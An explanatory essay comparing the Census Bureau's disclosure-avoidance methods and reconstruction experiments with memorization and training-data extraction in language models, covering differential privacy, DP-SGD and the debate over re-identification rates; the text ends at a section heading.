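# What census disclosure-control disputes teach about governing memorization in foundation models

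## How published statistics and trained models can reveal what went into them

Disclosure control is the practice of publishing statistics about a population without revealing what any one person, household or business reported. The US Census Bureau, which calls it disclosure avoidance, has practised it in some form for about a century. Memorization is a newer problem of a similar kind. Foundation models, which are large AI models trained on huge amounts of text and then adapted to many uses, sometimes repeat passages of that text word for word. The Bureau wants to publish useful tables and has promised secrecy to the people it counts, while a developer wants a capable model and has usually promised nothing to the people who wrote its training text.

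### What a census publishes, and who wants the detail

The United States counts its residents every ten years. The count in 2020 covered over 140 million housing units and a population of over 331 million, according to the Census Bureau's handbook for data users, *Disclosure Avoidance for the 2020 Census* (2021). Households report each member's age, sex, race, Hispanic origin and relationship to the householder. The Bureau keeps those answers confidential and publishes tables, most of them cross-tabulations, which count people by several characteristics at once, such as the number of adults in an area who reported being both Black and Hispanic.

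The Census Bureau publishes statistics for very small areas. The smallest is the census block, which is bounded by streets, streams or property lines and in a city generally looks like an ordinary city block, according to the Bureau's *What are census blocks?* (2011). The Bureau drew 8,132,968 blocks in the United States for 2020. Many have no residents, and the occupied ones have about 49 people on average, according to its *Protecting the Confidentiality of the 2020 Census Redistricting Data* (2021). States redraw legislative districts using a set of tables called the redistricting file. For each block, it has 63 categories of race, two of ethnicity and two of age, which makes 252 combinations. With only 49 people in a block, most combinations are empty and some contain one person. In *Comparing Differential Privacy With Older Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2021), the Bureau calculated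 that about 57 percent of the people counted in 2010 were the only ones in their block with their particular mix of sex, age in years, race and Hispanic origin.

The Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 count. Many were sums of others, and the Census Bureau's FAQ page *Disclosure Avoidance* puts the number of non-redundant statistics at about 8 billion, or some 25 per person. The Bureau held roughly six confidential facts about each person, so it released about four non-redundant statistics for every confidential fact.

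People want that detail for several purposes. State totals determine how many of the 435 House seats each state gets. States then draw the districts, using tables that federal law requires the Bureau to give them. Lawyers in voting-rights cases use the counts by race and voting age to estimate whether voters of different races favour different candidates, a use that Ford and Danahy (2021) discuss at length in *Understanding Differential Privacy and Its Impact on 2020 Census Data*. Federal programs also use census data to distribute money. In *Census Matters*, the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, identified 371 programs that used the data to direct more than $2.24 trillion to particular places in fiscal 2023. The Census Bureau's *Uses of Decennial Census Programs Data in Federal Funds Distribution* lists 353 programs and more than $2.8 trillion for fiscal 2021, using different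 criteria for which programs to include.

But those totals are weak evidence for the value of block-level detail. Medicare and Medicaid make up $1.65 trillion of POGO's figure, and some formulas need only a state's share of the national population, which the Bureau published exactly in 2020. Small places provide a stronger case for fine detail. Quinterno points out in *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities* that 59 percent of North Carolina's incorporated municipalities have no more than 2,500 residents. Without detailed tables, officials there cannot calculate a cancer rate or make a decent population forecast.

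### Why the answers are secret

Title 13 of the US Code governs the census. Section 9, which the Census Bureau's *Title 13* reproduces, forbids officials to publish anything from which a reader could identify the data that a particular person or business supplied. Section 214 sets the penalty at up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $5,000, or both. The ban covers more than names and addresses, because a table without names can still identify someone. In its guidance, the White House budget office tells agencies to consider, before releasing data, what an outsider could learn by combining it with all other available data, which it calls the mosaic effect.

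The Census Bureau gives two reasons for preventing disclosure. First, privacy concerns are among the most common reasons people give for not answering surveys, so a leak would damage later counts. Second, the census holds information that data brokers often lack and that someone could use for fraud or harassment. Many brokers sell names, addresses and birth dates, but fewer have data on a person's race or how the members of a household are related.

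Not every correct guess about a person is a disclosure, however, as two examples in the handbook show. Alice wants to know what race Bob reported. If she knows only that he lived in Montana in 2010, she can look up that 89.4 percent of people there reported being white alone, and guess that he did too. She will probably be right, but her guess would be just as good if Bob had never filled in the form. If Bob is instead the only resident of his block and Alice knows his address, she can read his race from the block's table, which she could not have done without his answer. Niloofar Mireshghallah, a computer scientist, uses the same test in a lecture on privacy and AI. In her example, a clinical trial's finding that smoking causes cancer leaks nothing about Alice, who took part, because the finding would stand without her, whereas "Alice has cancer" does (Mireshghallah, in *Differential Privacy*).

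### One household, four treatments

In an invented census block, 22 people live in eight households. Seven of the households, with 19 people in total, are white, and the eighth is an Asian American couple with one child. Anyone who knows the street can tell which household the "3" in the race table refers to. Every further table that splits the block by race therefore describes that family, and can reveal details such as the child's sex or whether the parents rent.

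| Treatment | White | Asian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As counted | 19 | 3 | 22 |
| Swapping | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| Coarsening (rounding to the nearest five) | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Suppression | withheld | withheld | 22 |
| Added noise | 21 | 2 | 23 |

With swapping, the agency exchanges the locations of two similar households before it makes any tables. Here the family trades places on paper with a white couple and child a few streets away. In its censuses from 1990 to 2010, the Bureau matched households on size and number of adults, among other things, so both blocks would keep the right number of residents and adults but have the wrong racial make-up. The Bureau kept the swapping rate and the matching rules secret, so users can't tell how far off a given table is. In one notorious case, according to the nonprofit Population Reference Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance in the 2020 Census*, the 2010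 data for a white couple living on Liberty Island, New York, were swapped with those of an Asian household.

Coarsening means publishing less precise statistics. *What Does "Coarsening" Look Like?* (Mather, 2026) lists rounding, merging small areas into larger ones, and giving ranges. Rounding works badly in the example because the rounded counts, 20 and 5, do not add up to the rounded total of 20, and a reader can still tell that a few Asian people live on the block. Merging works better. The agency could combine the block with its neighbours until the area held, say, sixty Asian residents, and then publish a true count. But the block's racial make-up would no longer be published, and in sparsely populated areas the merged area might have to be very large.

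Suppression means leaving the figure out. If the agency removes only the 3, a reader can recover it by subtracting 19 from the total of 22, so the agency must also remove the 19, a step called complementary suppression. If other tables give the Asian population of the surrounding area and of every other block in it, a reader can still recover the 3 by subtraction, so the agency must also remove a figure for a neighbouring block. Under the Bureau's 1970 rules, this block would have had no breakdown by race at all, because those rules required at least five people in each race that a table reported.

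To add noise, a computer draws a random number for each count, usually small and as likely to be negative as positive, and adds it to the count. Suppose it draws +1 for the white count, −2 for the Asian count and +2 for the total. The results are 20, 1 and 24, which don't sum, so a second step called post-processing adjusts them to whole numbers that do, perhaps 21, 2 and 23. A reader who sees the 2 cannot tell whether the true figure was 0, 2 or 4. The Bureau can publish the method that generates the noise, as it did for 2020, so users can work out the typical error. They could never do this with swapping. The noise does not shrink for small places. The Bureau gives the example that it could as easily add five people to an area of 100 as to one of 10,000. Errors largely cancel when a user adds many blocks together. For 2020 the Bureau set the amount of noise by differential privacy, a mathematical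 limit on how much one person's data can change the probability of any output.

Mather thinks no method is best in the abstract, and the example supports this. Someone drawing districts of equal population would be content with the swapped table because its head count is right, but an epidemiologist studying Asian Americans would much rather have the merged area. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) now classes both swapping and added noise as noise infusion, and a Commerce Department order has barred the Bureau from using either since June 2026.

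### How a language model holds on to its training text

A language model is a program that predicts the next token in a text, a token being a word or part of a word. Its developers first collect text, mostly from the web. Mireshghallah puts the amount for OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 13 trillion tokens. The model is a network of simple computing units, and the strength of each connection between them is a number called a weight. During training, a computer runs passages through the network and adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the actual next token. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, give the example of a model trained on fairy tales, which will probably continue "once upon a" with "time". To write more than one token, the software adds the predicted token to the text and runs the longer text through the network again.

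Thousands of stories begin that way, so the prediction doesn't expose anyone. The same procedure can also make a model memorize a document, so that the most likely continuation of some opening is the rest of that particular document. Cooper, a computer scientist, and Grimmelmann, a law professor, define the term for lawyers. They say a model has memorized a piece of training data when someone can get from it an exact or nearly exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. Extraction is deliberately getting the model to output such a copy. They use "regurgitation" when the model outputs one whatever the user intended.

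Cooper and Grimmelmann's main example comes from the *New York Times*, which sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Given the beginning of an article, GPT-4 continued it for hundreds of words, nearly all identical to the original. In one passage about taxi medallions, the differences were as slight as a missing "signature" before "yellow cabs". The prompts ran from a sentence to several paragraphs but did not contain the text that came out, so the economist Tyler Cowen's joke that the right way of measuring could read the day's lead article off a toothpick does not apply. Cooper and Grimmelmann conclude that the weights contain the copy from the time of training and that a prompt only brings it out. OpenAI called the newspaper's prompting misuse and suggested that it had picked its examples from many attempts. Such selection would affect estimates of how often copying happens, which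 is a separate question from whether the weights contain the copy.

Opinions differ widely on how often models memorize their training data. OpenAI has described memorization as a rare failure of training. Ted, a privacy researcher, rejects that in the blog post *Five things privacy experts know about AI*, arguing that all but the simplest models memorize by default and that nobody can say in advance which data points a model will keep. According to *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), known drivers include repetition in the training data, the way developers run the training, and any later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of text). Memorization is awkward to measure because a model that finishes a sentence correctly may have stored the sentence, or the ending may have been the obvious one. Alice's guess about Montana illustrates the same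 problem. *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) still lists telling memorization from generalization as an open research problem. Any count of successful extractions therefore needs a chance baseline, an estimate of how often the attack would seem to succeed by guessing or general knowledge alone.

What an outsider can try depends on how the developer releases the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone can download the model, run it without restrictions and examine its insides. With a hosted service such as ChatGPT, the weights stay on the company's computers, and users send prompts and get text back. The company can add filters, for example to refuse certain requests or check each answer against a database of copyrighted works. A filter can stop a memorized passage from reaching the user, but the passage is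 still in the weights.

### What the two custodians have in common

The Bureau and the model developer each hold a large body of data that outsiders cannot inspect. Each releases something computed from that data and cannot find out what else the recipients know. Alice can combine Bob's address with the block table, and someone probing a model can prompt it with a person's name or the first paragraph of an article. After the release, brokers sell new files and computers get faster, so a table that was safe when the agency published it may not stay safe. A custodian also cannot count on hearing about a successful attack. The Bureau has written that it knows of no re-identification (attaching a name to a nameless record) by a malicious outsider, and that it would not expect such a person to advertise one.

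A developer that publishes weights, like an agency that publishes a table, cannot recall the copies. A company running a hosted service can still watch what users ask, change its filters and replace the model.

How many of the mathematical and institutional lessons that statistical agencies have learned about this problem also apply to developers of foundation models? Four kinds of evidence help answer this question. Mathematicians have proved limits on what anyone can release without leaking the underlying data, and on how accurate protected releases can be. Researchers have attacked both census tables and language models to see what data they could recover, and others have measured how much accuracy agencies and developers lose when they add protection. The fourth kind is the record of decisions by agencies, courts, regulators and companies, including who chose the balance between privacy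 and accuracy and who objected.

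## What the mathematics proves about leakage and its price

### Working out ages from averages

Three people live on a census block, and the agency publishes only their mean age, 44, and their median age, 30. Their ages must add up to 132. The middle resident is 30, so the other two ages add up to 102. The youngest could be any age from 0 to 30, and each choice fixes the age of the oldest. The two published statistics therefore reduce the possible sets of ages from more than 300,000 to 31.

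Suppose the agency adds that exactly one resident is under 18. Then 18 possible sets of ages remain. If it also gives the adults' mean age as 60, the two adults' ages add up to 120. One of them is 30, so the other is 90 and the child is 12, which means four published figures are enough to determine all three ages exactly.

The mean and median in this example come from *Understanding Database Reconstruction Attacks on Public Data* (Garfinkel, Abowd and Martindale, 2018), which reconstructs an invented block of seven people. The imaginary agency withheld any statistic about fewer than three people, and some others that would have let readers work out the withheld figures by subtraction. The researchers wrote the remaining figures as 164 constraints on the residents' age, sex, race and marital status, then used a free program to search for values that satisfied them all. The search took about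 two seconds on a 2013 laptop, and only one set of seven people fitted. Leaving out the separate figures for men and for women raised the number of solutions to eight, but the same four people appeared in all eight, so the extra suppression did not protect them. In the 2010 census, more than 1.5 million blocks had between one and seven residents.

### Why a little noise does not help

An agency could add a little noise to its answers instead of withholding some. Dinur and Nissim (2003) proved in *Revealing information while preserving privacy* that this fails to protect privacy if the agency answers too many questions too accurately.

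In this setting, each person has one secret, such as whether they rent their home. Alice, the attacker, already knows enough other facts to tell everyone apart. She cannot ask about anyone by name, but she can describe any group by the facts she knows and ask how many renters it contains. Each answer may be wrong by up to some fixed amount.

Alice wants to learn which of 100 people rent their homes and which own them. She asks how many renters there are in every possible group, and each answer is off by up to 5. She then picks any list of renters and owners that comes within 5 of every answer. Such a list must exist, because the true one qualifies. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains why her list can be wrong about at most 20 people. If it were wrong about 21, at least 11 of the mistakes would be of the same kind, say renters she listed as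 owners. She asked about exactly those 11 people. The true count of renters among them is 11 and the count on her list is 0, and no answer can be within 5 of both. So when answers are off by up to 5 percent of the population, she correctly identifies at least 80 percent of the people as renters or owners.

Asking about every possible group among 100 people would take 2 to the power of 100 questions, which nobody can do. Dinur and Nissim therefore proved a practical version, in which Alice picks groups at random and the number of questions grows only in proportion to the population. Ordinary optimization software can then recover nearly all the secrets, provided the errors are well below the square root of the population. For a town of 10,000 people, that means errors well below 100. A random sample of the town would give errors of about 100, so the attack works when the published counts are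 clearly more accurate than a good survey.

The theorem requires Alice to have her background facts, although Cohen and colleagues write that one can relax this condition a good deal. The fast attack works even if only 75 percent of the answers are accurate. The questions also have to be varied. Counts of people with combinations of traits, such as blue eyes, brown hair and an August birthday, are varied enough, but a single histogram is not, and an agency can protect one with much less noise. Most census tables are cross-tabulations, so they appear vulnerable. The theorem does not establish how many tables an agency can publish before an attacker can reconstruct a real census, which is why the Census Bureau ran the attack on its own 2010 tables.

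Stopping this attack also does not ensure that people are protected. Suppose an agency picks half the population at random, computes every count from that half and doubles it. No attacker can then expect to get more than about 75 percent of the secrets right, because the attacker can only guess about the people left out. But the tables could still reveal everything about the people in the chosen half.

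### A limit on what one person's data can change

In a paper first presented in 2006, four computer scientists set aside particular attacks and put a limit on how much any one person's data could affect what the agency publishes. The expanded version is Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*. A procedure M that uses random numbers satisfies differential privacy with privacy budget ε (epsilon) if

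Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

for every pair of databases D and D′ that are identical except that one has one extra person, and for every set S of possible outputs. The letter e stands for the constant 2.718. D and D′ can trade places, so the inequality limits the ratio in both directions. With an epsilon of 0, Bob's presence makes no difference at all to the output. With an epsilon of 1, no output is more than 2.72 times as likely with him as without him.

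The condition must hold for every pair of neighbouring databases, whatever else an attacker knows. A fixed rule for rounding, merging or withholding gives each database one certain output. Unless the rule ignores the data, some pair of neighbouring databases gives different outputs, which makes the ratio of probabilities infinite and violates the condition. Any method that uses the data must therefore include some randomness.

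The method for a single count is to add a random number from the Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve that peaks at zero. Because one person can change a count by at most one, the noise needs a scale of 1/ε. With an epsilon of 1, the standard deviation is about 1.4, and the error exceeds 3 in about 5 percent of cases. The invented block from the previous section has 22 residents, of whom three are Asian. If the noisy count of Asian residents is 5, that result is 2.72 times as likely if the true number is 4 as if it is 3, which is weak evidence of a fourth Asian resident.

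The family of three has less protection than any one of its members. Removing the family lowers the count from 3 to 0, and the factors for each one-person change multiply, so a published 3 is about 20 times as likely with the family there as without it. To give the whole household the protection one person has at epsilon 1, the agency would need three times as much noise.

The privacy budgets of separate releases add up. A table that splits a block into 63 race categories uses no more of the budget than a single count, because each person falls into only one category, but a second table, by age, uses more. If an agency publishes 100 such tables with a total epsilon of 1, each table gets 0.01, and the noise in every figure has a standard deviation of about 141, nearly three times the population of an average occupied block. Variants of differential privacy that allow a tiny extra probability,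 δ (delta), on the right-hand side of the inequality need less noise. With bell-curve noise, their error grows with the square root of the number of tables. The Census Bureau used such a variant in 2020.

Epsilons add up even when the publishers don't know about each other. If two hospitals with some of the same patients each publish statistics with an epsilon of 1, those patients have a combined epsilon of 2. Later calculations on published output don't raise epsilon, so the Bureau can adjust its noisy counts until they sum correctly, and a data broker can combine them with any other file, at no further loss of privacy under this measure.

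Dwork and colleagues also proved that any useful statistic must leak some information. If epsilon is much smaller than one divided by the number of people, even replacing the whole population hardly changes the output, which therefore carries almost no information. If an agency publishes once and answers no further questions, its release will always fail to approximate some simple sums, unless the database is enormous compared with the detail of each record. An agency with a limited privacy budget therefore has to decide which questions to answer well.

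### How far a suspicion can rise

Suppose Alice thinks there is a 1 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 99, that Bob reported a particular race. If epsilon is 1, nothing the agency publishes can multiply those odds by more than 2.72, so her estimate can rise to at most about 2.7 percent. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula, in which an initial probability p can rise to at most e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p).

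| Epsilon | Suspicion of one in a million | Suspicion of 1% | Suspicion of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00011% | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 0.00027% | 2.7% | 73% |
| 4 | 0.0055% | 36% | 98% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 99.6% | 99.995% |

In this table, epsilon limits the effect of changing Bob's answers. An epsilon that limits the effect of adding or removing him can be up to twice as large when converted to the table's definition.

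Statewide figures such as Montana's can change Alice's estimate for Bob even if he never filled in the form. Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, therefore compare what she would conclude in two settings that differ only in Bob's data, rather than her opinions before and after publication. So the 1 percent in the example must be her estimate after reading everything the agency could have published without using his answers.

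An epsilon of 10 guarantees almost nothing, since it allows a 1 percent suspicion to become near certainty. But a release with that epsilon doesn't necessarily expose Bob, because pure epsilon limits the most revealing output the procedure could ever produce, however unlikely. With bell-curve noise, very revealing outputs are extremely rare, and a single epsilon-delta pair is a poor summary of how rare.

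Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, replace the pair with a curve. Someone testing whether Bob's record is in the data can err by raising a false alarm or by missing the record. For each rate of false alarms, the curve f gives the lowest possible rate of misses. Kulynych and colleagues prove that if an attack would succeed with probability b without the release, it succeeds with probability at most 1 − f(b) with it. The same bound holds whether the attacker wants to pick out a record, guess a trait or reconstruct an entry.

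The state-level data from the 2020 census have an epsilon of 10.6. Under the standard conversion, the release could raise an attacker's chance of success by more than 99 percentage points. A more careful method gives 73 points, and a newer one gives 52, for instance a rise from about 24 to 76 percent. That is still a large rise, though it assumes an attacker who already knows every record except one.

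For a disease that one person in 10,000 has, the attacker's estimated gain in accuracy is close to zero. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because someone who always answers "no" is already right 99.99 percent of the time. A harder test is to pick the right value out of 10,000 equally likely ones. With noise of this strength, the formula allows the attacker's chance of success to rise a hundredfold, from 0.01 percent to about 1 percent, though the attacker would still be wrong about 99 times out of 100.

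The better calculation also improves accuracy. Kulynych and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to judge whether film reviews were positive, and capped the possible gain in attack success at 15 points. The older calculation overestimated that gain, so it required more noise than was needed to meet the cap. Using less noise under their method raised the model's accuracy from 52 to 70 percent.

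### Private training

The same definition applies to a language model, with the training text as the database and the finished weights as the published output. Martín Abadi and colleagues at Google described the standard method, DP-SGD, in 2016. It changes ordinary training in three places.

In ordinary training, the computer works out one gradient from a batch of examples. The gradient is a list with one number per weight that shows how to change the weights to improve the predictions. In private training, the computer works out a separate gradient for each example and clips it, which means shrinking it if its length exceeds a cap. Suppose a model has only two weights, an example's gradient is (3, 4), and the cap is 1. The gradient has length 5, so the computer shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). The direction stays the same, but the cap limits how far any one example can push the model.

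Next, the computer sums the clipped gradients and adds a random number to each entry, with a spread proportional to the cap. It then uses the noisy sum to update the weights. Each update is a small differentially private release, like a noisy count.

The last change is to account for privacy loss, which adds up over thousands of training updates. An accounting program tracks the total, counting less for each update because it uses only a random batch, which probably leaves out any given example. At the end, the developer can state an epsilon and a delta for the whole run. According to Kulynych and colleagues, attackers in the worst-case setting have come close to the limits that modern accounting gives, so the totals don't overstate the worst-case loss by much. Attackers who see only the finished model do worse, as Swanberg and colleagues found when they attacked a privately trained GPT-2.

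After a model is trained with differential privacy, generating text from it uses no more of the privacy budget, so the guarantee covers all of its output. But the guarantee applies to each training example separately. If Bob's address occurs in 50 examples, the epsilon for his address is up to 50 times as large.

### Why rare cases cost the most

Clipping and noise affect rare information the most. If a thousand examples in a batch push a weight the same way, their combined push can be a thousand times the cap, and noise about the size of the cap barely matters. A fact that occurs in one example can push no harder than the cap, so the noise hides it. This protects Bob, but it also keeps the model from learning the fact.

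In 2019, the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman gave an influential explanation of why a program may need to memorize to be accurate. Suppose a program learns to name birds from 1,000 photos, and 200 of them are each the only photo of their species. Some of the 200 may be flukes whose species will never appear again. Others show species that will each make up about one in a thousand future photos, and the program can't tell which are which. Memorizing a fluke does almost no harm to accuracy, but failing to memorize a species that recurs means misnaming it every time. The best policy is therefore to memorize all 200. If most of them show species that recur, a program that doesn't memorize them will misname up to a fifth of future photos.

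Feldman measures memorization by how much more often the program gets an example right when that example is in its training data. Differential privacy limits this difference. If the program would name Bob's bird correctly 1 percent of the time without his photo, then under a privacy budget (epsilon) of 1, adding the photo can raise that to at most 2.7 percent. Small budgets therefore conflict with accuracy on rare cases.

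The argument depends on the data having a long tail, meaning many rare types that together make up a large share. Web text probably has one. But Feldman's theorem is about memorizing labels, and a program can remember which name goes with an unusual beak without being able to reproduce the photo. The theorem does not show that a language model has to store a news article word for word to write well.

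### Reconstructing a record and detecting it

A proof in *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction* (Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues, 2026) makes that gap precise. The paper distinguishes two meanings of memorization. In the first, an attacker can extract the training example. In the second, the model only contains information about the example, which is often enough for membership inference, or testing whether a given item was in the training data.

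Their simplest example is a database in which every person has 100 random yes-or-no answers. The custodian groups the answers in pairs and publishes, for each person, only whether the two answers in each pair are the same or different. Nobody can use this to recover the record of a given person, Bob, because each of his answers is still equally likely to be yes or no. But someone who already has his full record can check whether it matches a published row. With 1,000 people in the database, the chance that the record of someone outside it matches a row by accident is about one in a trillion. So an attacker who finds a match can be almost certain that Bob is in the database, even though the published data isn't enough to reconstruct his answers.

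Attackers can often tell whether someone is in a dataset from statistics that are too rough for reconstruction. If an agency publishes the averages of many traits, each person in the data shifts those averages very slightly towards their own traits, and an attacker can add up the shifts. *Membership Inference Attacks* (Honaker, Nanayakkara and Vadhan, 2025), a set of Harvard lecture slides, gives rough limits for both attacks. In a database of 10,000 people, reconstruction needs published shares to be accurate to within about one percentage point, while membership inference can work with errors of up to about ten points if the agency publishes a million traits.

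Bun, Ullman and Vadhan proved that publishing useful averages of many traits under differential privacy requires more people than roughly the square root of the number of traits. A study of a million DNA positions would need more than about 1,000 people. Kaplan and colleagues used the artificial data from that proof but required only protection against extraction. They added enough noise to protect each trait separately, without the extra noise needed to cover all the traits together, and proved that this protects against extraction. Under this weaker requirement, the number of people no longer has to grow with the square root of the number of traits.

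So preventing reconstruction alone can be much less demanding. But the proof covers only one artificial kind of data, and it counts an attack as a success only if the attacker knew little about the record beforehand. The paper stresses that its definition gives less privacy than differential privacy. How much a custodian gives up by using the weaker definition depends on what membership in the database reveals. Learning that Bob is in a census reveals little because nearly everyone is, but learning that he is in a study of HIV patients reveals his diagnosis.

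### What no theorem settles

Dwork and colleagues call epsilon "a parameter chosen by policy". To make that choice easier, Kazan and Reiter (2023), in *Prior-itizing Privacy*, propose that the agency first set a limit on how likely a disclosure may become, then calculate the epsilon that keeps to that limit. I think this is progress, because officials can argue more sensibly about a probability than about an exponent, though they still have to pick the probability.

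The epsilon needed to protect a secret also depends on how easy the secret is to guess. Swanberg and colleagues calculated the epsilon that would keep an attacker's advantage below 5 percent, a threshold they say is arbitrary. An epsilon of 17.8 is enough for a random nine-digit number, which is almost impossible to guess beforehand. Names in a company's emails need 2.37, and the most popular numerical passwords need 0.25. A training corpus contains all three, yet developers often aim for an epsilon of 10 or less, a custom with no theorem behind it. Kulynych and colleagues warn against assuming that an attacker starts with an unrealistically poor guess, because this makes the risk look smaller than it is.

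Mathematics also cannot decide what counts as harm. After a study of smokers, an insurer that knows Bob smokes might raise his premium. Differential privacy does not prevent this, and it may be little comfort to Bob that the insurer would have done the same without his data in the study. Dwork and colleagues also considered publishing the full records of a few people chosen at random. Each person's risk would be tiny, but somebody would be exposed every time. They rejected this "lottery" as unpalatable and wrote their definition to exclude it. Another group might have accepted it without making a mathematical error.

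## Experiments that rebuilt census records from published tables

In 2015 the Census Bureau set up a team to test whether its protection of the 2010 census could withstand reconstruction, the rebuilding of individual records from published tables. Dinur and Nissim had proved twelve years earlier that reconstruction was possible in theory, and the team tried it on the Bureau's own tables. *Declaration of John M. Abowd* (Abowd, 2021), submitted in a lawsuit over census records when Abowd was the Bureau's chief scientist, describes the results as "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming". Critics replied that a random number generator would have reconstructed the records nearly as well.

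### From tables to records

The Bureau had two confidential files, one holding people's edited answers and the other made from it by swapping households. It calculated its tables from the swapped file, and the attack tried to rebuild that file from the tables alone. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account, which the *Harvard Data Science Review* published in 2025.

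The team used 34 of the 180 sets of tables from the census. Eighteen cover blocks and count residents by race, Hispanic origin, sex and age, with most ages in groups of about five years. The other 16 give ages in single years for census tracts, which are larger areas averaging about 4,200 people.

As with the invented block of seven people, the team turned each published number into an equation that the missing records had to satisfy. *Staring-Down the Database Reconstruction Theorem* (Abowd, 2018) explains how the team solved the equations. With two sexes, 115 ages, 63 racial categories and a yes or no for Hispanic origin, a resident could have any of 28,980 combinations. The software first used counts of zero to rule out combinations. If a tract had no Asian men aged 83, for example, it excluded them from every block in the tract. It then searched for a list of residents that reproduced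 all the published counts and kept the first one it found.

The records for some blocks can be rebuilt without software. One block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident in 2010. One table shows that this person was white, another that he was a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he was not Hispanic. A block in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents, and only one list of 16 people fits its tables. The list includes only one man in his late sixties, who is white, while 12 of the 16 residents are Black. Anyone who knows that a 68-year-old man lives on the block can learn the race on his record.

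The team also checked whether other lists would fit the tables. For each block, the software calculated the largest share of records that could differ between two lists that both fit. In 70 percent of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, that share was zero, so only one list was possible. Nationwide, no more than about 20 percent of records could differ, and only in race or Hispanic origin. Two of the tables together give the number of men and women in each of 38 age groups on every block, so an attacker can copy the sex and age group of every resident from them. An outsider can run the same check because it uses only published data.

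The team then compared its reconstruction with the original, pre-swapping answers. About 92 percent of the reconstructed records matched a real person's block, sex, age group, race and Hispanic origin, but only 47 percent also had the right age in years. In blocks with fewer than ten people, the match rate using age groups fell to 74 percent. Swapping explains the drop, since the Bureau's own swapped file matched the original answers at the same rate in those blocks.

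This first stage exposed an inconsistency in the Bureau's rules. The Bureau released individual records from the 2010 census for only a 10 percent sample and named no area with fewer than 100,000 people, yet its tables amounted to a nearly complete set of records for everyone, block by block. Whether the stricter rule was right depends on what an outsider could do with the records.

### From records to names

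The reconstructed records had no names, so the team took names from files that the Bureau had bought between 2009 and 2011 from companies such as Experian. These files listed names, addresses, sexes and birth dates. The team worked out the census block for each address and looked for a reconstructed record on that block with the same sex and age. When it found one, it copied the race and Hispanic origin from that record to the named person. The Bureau calls this suspected match a putative re-identification. The match counted as confirmed if it agreed with the person's confidential census answers on everything, including race and Hispanic origin.

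Of the 287 million usable records in the commercial files, only 106 million had the right person on the right block with the right sex and age group. The team therefore ran the attack again with ideal data, using the identities, blocks, sexes and ages from the census itself but leaving out race and Hispanic origin.

In July 2018, Abowd's slides still described the risk of re-identification as small. The team announced its first results with names in February 2019. Using the commercial files, it had found suspected matches for 138 million people, or 45 percent of the population, and confirmed 52 million of them, or 17 percent of the population. An attacker would have been right 38 percent of the time. Abowd's declaration added that with ideal data, the team confirmed 179 million of 238 million suspected matches, or 75 percent. The success rate with commercial files was 72 percent in blocks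 with fewer than ten people and 21 percent in blocks with a thousand or more.

The fuller paper reports somewhat higher rates. It counted a match if the ages fell in the same age group, while the first version required them to be within a year of each other. Using commercial files, it confirmed 68 million of 166 million suspected matches, and using ideal data, 209 million of 268 million.

### How much guessing explains

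The 52 million correct matches are weaker evidence of a serious breach than they seem, because the Bureau had not calculated how many it would have got by guessing. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) pointed this out in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*. They noticed that the reconstruction matched real people about three times as often in large blocks as in small ones. The technique ought to work best in small blocks, where there are fewer people to tell apart. Guessing would work better in large blocks, because they are more likely to contain a person of any given description.

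They tested the idea by filling 10,000 simulated blocks with random people, using the national distribution of ages and sexes and realistic block sizes. They then drew 10,000 more random combinations of age and sex, looked for each one in a block, and found it 52.6 percent of the time. To add race and Hispanic origin, they assumed that everyone belonged to the largest group on the block, which is right for 77.8 percent of people. The expected match on all four characteristics was then 40.9 percent, compared with the 46.48 percent the Bureau had reported for its reconstruction.

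Ruggles and Van Riper also noted that when the Bureau reran its attack after swapping half of all households, the match rate fell only from 44.6 to 42.7 percent. If replacing half the real people barely affects the result, they argued, most of the matches must be coincidences. Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, uses the term "non-attack" for predicting that a person's race is the majority race on their block. Anyone can make this prediction, and the Bureau intends its tables to reveal that majority.

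The simulation overstates how well guessing works because it counts a random person as a match if anyone on the block fits the description, so several guesses can match the same resident. Abowd and colleagues pair each guess with at most one resident, and call the match rates from the looser method spurious. They also repeated the swapping test with new settings. The share of reconstructed records that agreed with the original answers on age group, race and the other characteristics was 91 percent when 5 percent of households were swapped and 63 percent when half were swapped, a larger drop than coincidence alone would produce.

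In blocks with fewer than ten people, the simulation also guessed correctly in only 2.6 percent of cases, while the Bureau's reconstruction was correct in just over 20 percent. Ruggles and Van Riper explain that the tables give ages in five-year groups, so someone picking a year at random from the right group will be correct a fifth of the time. They thereby concede that the tables reveal the age group. They also write that anyone can easily rearrange one set of tables into individual records with near-perfect accuracy. Neither side disputes that the tables can be turned into records, but they disagree about whether the records reveal anything about a person that an outsider could not have guessed.

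### Whether other reconstructions would fit

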